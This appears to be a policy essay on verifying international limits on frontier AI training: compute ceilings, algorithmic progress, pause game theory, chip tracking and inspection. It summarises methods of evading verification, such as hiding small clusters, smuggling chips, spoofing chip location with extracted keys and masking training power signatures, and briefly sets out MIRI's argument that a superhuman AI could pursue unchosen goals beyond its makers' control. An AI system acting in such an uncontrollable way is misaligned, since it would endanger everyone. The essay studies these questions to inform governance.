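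The MIRI draft would require a year's notice, during which the other parties could act to prevent the departing country from building superintelligence. Finke wants governments to be willing to sign, and expects them to insist on a way out. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult, because they think a single country that built superintelligence could cause human extinction. With four months' notice, a country that already had 100,000 H100s could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's about two months after leaving. Other governments would have roughly six months from the announcement to persuade it, stop it or start training models of their own.

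## How better algorithms and growing compute would erode a limit on AI

MIRVs let both sides add thousands of warheads under SALT I's ceiling on launchers. A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run would have the same weakness if developers kept getting more capability from each operation through better algorithms and training data. Researchers usually measure these gains in *algorithmic efficiency* by how much less compute is needed to reach a given level of capability.

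The comparison with MIRVs fails in several respects, most of them unfavorable to a compute ceiling. MIRVs took nine years to multiply American missile warheads by 4.3. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cautious estimate, developers would get a 4.3-fold gain from them in about 16 months. The weight a missile can lift limits how many warheads it can carry, and SALT II could cap each new land-based missile at ten because both sides watched flight tests. Algorithms have no known limit of this kind, and satellites cannot detect a change in a few lines of code. MIRVs also helped only the countries that built them, while anyone can use a published training method, including developers in countries outside the treaty.

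A compute ceiling may have one advantage over SALT I, which did nothing to slow MIRVs. A limit on large training runs could deprive researchers of some of the experiments they need to improve their algorithms.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for language models to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

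*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the efficiency with which AI models use compute grows by a factor of about 6 each year. The researchers placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single numerical scale. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three Llama families, because models in the same family differ in size but share algorithms and data. Within these families, capability rose on average by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The best models were improving by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

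That figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the 0.168. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the two estimates differ so much. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 60 in an average that gives some levels more weight, based on the author's judgment. For the following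 year, the author expected a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

Extrapolating from only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, gives this example and, after reviewing the evidence, estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and adds that developers may be tuning their models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress.

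The table applies these rates to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the level in the MIRI draft treaty. It shows how long it would be before a run of that size could match what needed 10^26 FLOP when the ceiling took effect. The last column shows how often governments would have to halve the ceiling to hold capability steady.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 | Months between halvings |
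|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Factor of 3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Factor of 6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Factor of 16 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Factor of 60 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

For example, if algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in log(100)/log(6) = 2.6 years. After that time, a run of just under 10^22 FLOP, small enough to escape supervision under the MIRI draft, could match one that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start.

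These figures are for matching an existing capability. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes the caveat that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend what the best systems can do. A ceiling might therefore delay new levels of capability for longer than the table suggests, but do less to keep other developers from reaching the current level.

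### Whether a ceiling would slow the gains

All the rates in the table come from years in which developers were also using far more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether algorithmic progress is separate from that growth in compute. They trained small language models, removed improvements such as newer ways of normalizing a network's signals, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested, including the change of basic design, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain in efficiency at small scale. Adding estimates from other studies brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain over 11 years implied by the 2024 Epoch estimate.

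Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. As the researchers trained both designs to better scores, the transformer's advantage in compute grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29. Their measurements, extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, imply a total gain of a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run. If governments capped that size, developers would keep the gains they had but could not increase them by building larger models.

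The experiments behind this argument used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates from them to 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. The experiments also did not test better data, which, according to the essay, explains much of the recent progress. Companies have hired firms to produce training material and have used existing models to write more of it, and a ceiling on the size of training runs would not stop either practice.

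*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) presents evidence that ceilings would do little to slow research. It lists 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute spent on developing each one. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP, because they made the same calculation run more efficiently. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

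But Barnett could count only published experiments, so the total leaves out failed attempts and later tests that confirmed an idea on a large model. Experiments have also been using more compute. Among improvements that needed a significant amount, compute use grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

The two studies are compatible if researchers can find ideas with little compute but need large runs to learn which ones work at scale. A ceiling would then slow progress without stopping it, and researchers would put more effort into methods suited to small runs. If the ceiling cut the yearly gain from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, for example, it would take 6.6 years instead of 2 before a 10^24 run could match a 10^26 run. No study has measured the size of this effect.

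Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft. Inspectors could track and regularly interview leading researchers, who are still few enough that a secret program might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. This would work much less well if AI systems did the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that automating research could also make algorithms improve faster.

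### Capability that the training count misses

Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though each answer takes much more compute. If so, a developer that stayed under a 10^24 ceiling could roughly match a conventional model that needed 10^25.

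A treaty could also limit run-time compute, but that limit would be harder to verify. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If dangerous performance required a lot of run-time compute, developers would need big clusters, which a training limit would already place under monitoring. If a few chips were enough, inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere.

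*Distillation* would let developers pass on the benefits of a training run above the ceiling. They train a small model on a larger model's answers, and it learns much of what the larger one can do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Models that companies had trained before the ceiling took effect could also serve as teachers. Developers usually count only the small model's training compute. Governments could close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, but inspectors would then need to know where the training data came from.

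Post-training adds capability too. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single post-training technique can improve a model as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 5 to 30 would. There is too little public data to say how fast these techniques are improving.

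The MIRI draft limits post-training separately, much as SALT II limited MIRVs within its ceiling on launchers. But post-training has usually taken much less compute than pre-training, so a high limit might not restrain it.

Combining methods can yield less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A model that used run-time compute, distillation and reinforcement learning would probably also gain less than the product of the three estimates.

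### Why a verified pause gets harder to keep

Halting frontier training would remove the need to choose a FLOP ceiling for new models, but the number of chips could still grow. Gan models a pause by a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop capabilities research and continue safety research, while their installed compute doubles every six months. Either country could secretly resume capabilities research.

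Suppose the follower does so while the leader keeps its promise. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. Absorbing methods provides 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. If the follower started on the first day of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months.

The longer the follower waits to start a secret program, the more chips it will have. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. Even so, a program that started after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. The gap in capability between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less and less time to discover a breakout and respond.

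The model then calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. It gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for standing still while the other advances. If the leader detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own program and both countries are in a race. A follower that expects to be caught with probability p therefore has an expected payoff of 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) from cheating. This is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the pause once p reaches 32 percent.

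To achieve that probability in less time, the countries need more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

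The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, at least one country would prefer a race to paying for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could cooperate for 31.8 months. A secret program started after that could not catch up before the restart scheduled for month 36, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not cooperate at all.

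The two countries could also agree that the follower would do as much safety research as the leader. This would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both, and cooperation would last 25.5 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only 10.9 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, not from evidence. The catch-up times come from scenario figures by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can restart at once, and that the leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. A two-month delay in restarting cuts the length of cooperation from 18.9 months to 10.9. Cooperation lasts 12.4 months if growing compute also shortens the time the leader would need to gain that advantage. Two countries with equal compute could not start the agreement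 at the assumed monitoring cost, even with the follower six months behind.

The pause also looks more fragile because the model assumes the follower wins once it passes the leader's paused systems. Yet in the same simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so the follower's breakout would fail if only getting there first mattered. Agreements might also last longer if they were repeated, rather than decided once as in the model, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

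Two omissions point the other way. The cost of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The threat to restart may also be hard to believe. Under the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of catastrophic risk, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous and before monitoring becomes too expensive.

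### A ceiling on chips during a halt

Judging from the model, a halt in training may need a ceiling on chips to last, though Gan does not propose one. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because compute grows. If both countries also froze their stocks of chips, a secret program would need at least 12 months to catch up whenever it began. Monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by at most 0.86, well below its gain of 1.5, so at the assumed payoffs cooperation would remain worthwhile as the pause went on.

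SALT I halted construction of missile silos, which also capped their number. An AI pause that stops training but still allows companies to buy chips, however, limits what each country has built without limiting how fast it could build the next system.

Plan A's supporters would object that freezing the number of chips would also limit what companies could offer their customers and how much safety research they could do. Governments could instead slow the growth of compute. In the model, this would let a pause last longer, but the time left to respond would still shrink. Governments could also keep buying chips and shorten the pause, or require faster detection each year. Gan suggests both, among other remedies.

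### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

Governments could write reductions into a treaty so that its ceiling fell as algorithms improved. The timetables in START I and New START gave the two sides years to reach ceilings they had already chosen, but a compute ceiling would have to keep falling to limit AI as much as it did at first.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to set a fixed rate for lowering the ceiling. Suppose governments lowered a 10^24 ceiling by a factor of 3 each year, but algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year. After two years, a run at the ceiling would be worth about 11 times as much as intended. If governments assumed a factor of 10 and the true figure was 3, the ceiling would be about 11 times lower than necessary after two years, and many harmless projects would need an exception or have to stop.

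Treaty members could adjust the ceiling according to tests of models trained just below it. Ho and colleagues' method might help show when progress speeds up. In their simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so a treaty body would need other evidence before acting.

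Every revision would also give a government a chance to refuse, as Russia did when the United States asked to amend the ABM Treaty. If the ceiling fell automatically unless both sides agreed to stop it, neither government could block a reduction alone. Governments might then hesitate to sign, since they could not know how far the ceiling would fall.

Lower ceilings also require monitoring smaller clusters. After a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a single H100 could complete in 16 weeks a training run that needed 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if one consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

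Lowering a ceiling has no effect on models that developers have already trained. Developers make many copies of a model while training it, and Barnett notes that no one can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments would therefore have to lower the ceiling before anyone trained a dangerous model beneath it. Scher and colleagues recommend a low starting ceiling partly because nobody knows what size of training run would produce such a model.

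## Whether AI chips can be counted as missile launchers were

Unlike the missile silos that SALT limited, an AI chip is small enough to carry and can switch between serving customers and training new models. To check a compute ceiling, inspectors would have to find the data centers, count the chips in them, follow new chips from the factory, confirm that the chips stayed in place and learn what they were computing. Arms inspectors have done similar work for most of these tasks, but nobody can yet reliably tell what a chip is computing if the government that owns it wants to keep that secret.

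### Finding the data centers

Large data centers are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Publicly available satellite images show the power lines of aluminum smelters, which use a similar amount of electricity.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data center would have to be before outsiders could no longer find it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. The table gives their findings, except for the last column, which assumes the same chip speed as the MIRI draft treaty.

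| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, hard to conceal | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

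Satellites are good at finding data centers that draw about 10 megawatts or more. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters, but cooling towers would make it stand out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that recognizes data centers. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

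Electricity records help less, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock. The records would only give inspectors a list of places to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody had secretly turned one into a data center.

Hidden chips matter more under a lower ceiling, as hidden warheads do. Ten thousand chips would need about 19 months to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4, so satellites would probably find any cluster large enough to quickly exceed a ceiling at that level. But the same ten thousand chips could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

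In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI judge that a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. They expect advances in distributed training to let many such clusters share one training run, working together as one large data center.

Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These may be scattered among many owners, but a government that collected a tenth of them could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, though they cannot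 rule it out.

### Counting chips and following them from the factory

Once inspectors are inside a data center, counting the chips is fairly easy. Scher and Thiergart write that governments could start immediately, by sending people to count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors could open a random sample of servers instead of all of them. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If the operator had emptied one server in 20, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty server.

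Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because the chips come from very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could register each chip and follow it to a monitored data center, much as American monitors at Votkinsk counted mobile missiles leaving the factory. In an emergency, governments could shut the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could now build a secret factory for frontier chips.

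Tracking from the factory would miss the millions of chips already sold, so inspectors would still need a one-time search for those. New chips could also disappear in transit. The Soviet armed forces were the only customer for Votkinsk's missiles, whereas distributors in many countries buy and resell AI chips. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how chips are smuggled to China. Smugglers usually use a shell company to import them legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them on, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

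### Confirming where the chips are

Many recent chips hold a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look nearer.

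This method gives only a chip's general location, so many owners would prefer it to a visit from inspectors. Its main weakness is the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the expected place while the chip was elsewhere. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would know something was wrong but not where the chip was.

Researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, according to Transformer, and Nvidia now uses a location tool on a larger scale. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, which identifies their chips and reports where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's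 count.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory and let companies carry them out through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association objected that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could comply. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, found signals to be the cheapest option. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

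These are American measures against smuggling, and they depend on an American company's tool. China would probably not trust Nvidia to report where its chips were, and the United States would want its own way to check chips that Chinese companies make.

### Learning what the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence about what thousands of chips have been doing over several months. The paper calls these layers because each is meant to work largely on its own, so that a government would have to defeat all six to cheat.

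| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip has run | Governments may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements, compared with declared work | Probably needs a separate computing center that both sides trust |
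| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Agents, hacking and intercepted signals | Other governments cannot easily check it |

Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have done much more to develop them and test them against attacks.

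Several of the technical methods support what Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. The operator declares everything its chips have done, and inspectors check the declaration, partly by re-running a sample of the work. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to more than 99.6 percent. By comparison, the American government's account of its own plutonium was off by 2.5 percent.

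Inspectors might learn part of the answer from a power meter. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an innocent data center would set off about three false alarms daily. Inspectors with a full day of data could instead use a much stricter test, which falsely flags one operator in a thousand.

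Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step very widely, which hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. The stricter test still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In small-scale training, the disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

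The power readings all came from a simulation, and readings from real data centers may be messier. Other equipment whose power use follows a similar rhythm would also trigger the detection software. A ceiling would allow smaller training runs, so inspectors who detected training would still have to find out how large the run was and whether it was permitted.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers to customers but not the enormous volume of data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code.

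The other methods are mostly still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record a cluster's network traffic for later checks, though the device could not find undeclared chips. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs declared work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes monitoring the radiation that computers emit as they run code, and calls for more research into whether this would be practical.

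Estimates of how long it would take to build a usable verification system range from about two years for one device to about five for a full system. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

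A full shutdown would be much easier to check, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when inspectors cannot settle their doubts. But Plan A and the MIRI draft would both let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell running a model from training one.

### What inspectors could learn

An inspector who looks too closely at a warhead may learn something about how to build one, but an inspector who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself. To re-run a company's training, inspectors would also need its code and data, which are trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work too. Coe and Vaynman found a tension between transparency and security in arms control, and Harack and colleagues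 call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they studied.

The monitoring equipment is a risk too. A device that records all the traffic between chips would be very useful to spies, and a government that controlled a remote off-switch could use it to sabotage a rival.

Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have inspected and that runs only calculations they have agreed on. It could re-run part of a company's work and show inspectors only whether the results matched. They also recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive sites where possible. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large-scale computing to protect smaller users' privacy, and would require several parties to approve any action taken through the equipment.

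Some current chips offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine that processes it. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic used such methods in a demonstration. Each could inspect the code, which then ran on data they kept private from each other. But the three organizations were cooperating, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a hostile state.

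New START's inspectors counted warheads that stayed under covers. Inspectors checking a compute ceiling would likewise need to learn only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. To do that without seeing the model, they would need hardware and software that both governments had checked for hidden flaws.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspection

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to ones that nuclear inspectors have already dealt with. He considers only AI training that uses thousands of specialized chips and is checked through mechanisms built into those chips. He expects the main difficulties to be fear of exposing secrets, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers.

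He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and that nearly all countries disclose the sites of their nuclear power plants to inspectors. Revealing the location of a data center is no worse. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, including the disruption to work. He thinks that making and running the chip mechanisms could also become affordable, but only after more research.

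Because precedents are lacking, Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend. International nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all the facilities that countries declared. But before 1991 they were not set up to look for secret facilities, and Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones they visited. Governments then gave the inspectors wider powers. Baker finds no major known failure in the strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would start with the same weakness as the inspections that failed in Iraq.

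Baker himself calls the necessary preparations "tall orders", and they are far from complete. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, governments cannot yet rely on the tools for metering compute on chips, proving how a model was trained, or checking computations without revealing their contents.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, object that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts can check independently. They know of no similar way to detect the harm an AI system might cause. This is a strong objection to limits on what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure power. Still, the reason for limiting compute is the danger of the models it produces.

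AI also changes faster than weapons do. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors of AI would have to keep revising their procedures.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that verification was a dominant concern in proposals for international agreements. Many of the writers doubted that anyone could monitor fast-changing software developed by private companies, and Hatz presents Baker as a counterpoint. Others accept that chips are easier to control than software, but note that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear case resembles a developer publishing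 a model's weights. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows them which approaches failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but Baker's argument does require the two inspection problems to be similar.

Better technology alone would not settle how much verification is enough. War on the Rocks points out that in the 1963 test ban talks, neither side got its figure for yearly inspections from a seismologist. Each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Negotiators of a compute ceiling would likewise have to decide how many hidden chips to tolerate. They might accept 10,000 under a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which that many chips would take a year and a half to break. They could not accept 10,000 under a limit of 10^24,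 because the same chips would break it much sooner.

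## Whether rival governments would accept a ceiling, a halt or neither

Inspectors would have nothing to check unless Washington and Beijing wanted a limit on AI. So far they have agreed to talk about its risks and, by Washington's account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither has accepted a limit on building it. The governments' advisers and critics want anything from a ceiling to a complete halt, and some want no agreement at all. They disagree mainly about whether a lead in AI could become decisive, and about whether the danger lies in what a rival would do with powerful AI or in anyone building it.

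### Negotiated limits and transparency

Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, argued in his last months for talks with China on AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, doubted that governments would accept a pause in development or a world regulator. They argued that no great power had ever given up developing a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The nearest counterexample supports their caution, because the United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program.

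Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese presidents to begin with a private conversation about the dangers each of them saw. They expected diplomats to have less time than in the Cold War, because AI was developing faster than nuclear weapons had and private companies were building it. About a month after their article appeared, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a government dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Experts from the two countries have also held discreet unofficial talks, where they agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and that the two sides needed a shared glossary of AI terms.

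Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a similar case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on a pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Employees of AI companies had called for negotiated limits in a letter that July.

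Washington and Moscow could start with ceilings because their satellites already counted each other's missile silos. For AI, Dario Amodei would start with transparency. Nobody outside an AI company can see how quickly its models are improving, so without evaluators inside each company, competitors would have little reason to trust each other to keep to an agreed pace. Agreeing to slow down might also break antitrust law, so the companies would probably need their governments' permission.

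### A halt below the danger level

MIRI, whose draft treaty would end frontier training, expects that an AI system far more capable than people would pursue goals its makers had not chosen, and that they could not stop it. A missile, by contrast, harms nobody until a government fires it, and during the Cold War each government had good reason not to. If MIRI is right, it would make no difference which country had built the AI system or whether the other had one too, so a ceiling high enough to allow such a system would protect no one.

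On this view, parity can even increase the risk. Suppose each country that builds such a system has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, with global consequences. If two countries each build one under an equal ceiling, instead of only one country doing so, the risk rises from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), assuming the failures are independent.

The argument requires a limit below the danger level, and nobody knows where that level is. MIRI proposes setting the limit low enough to leave a wide margin, which would also stop many safe training runs. A government that doubts the danger will mainly see the training runs it would have to give up.

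### Staying ahead without an agreement

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, reject both ceilings and halts in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. Countries compete over chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these suits inspections or ceilings. According to a footnote, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

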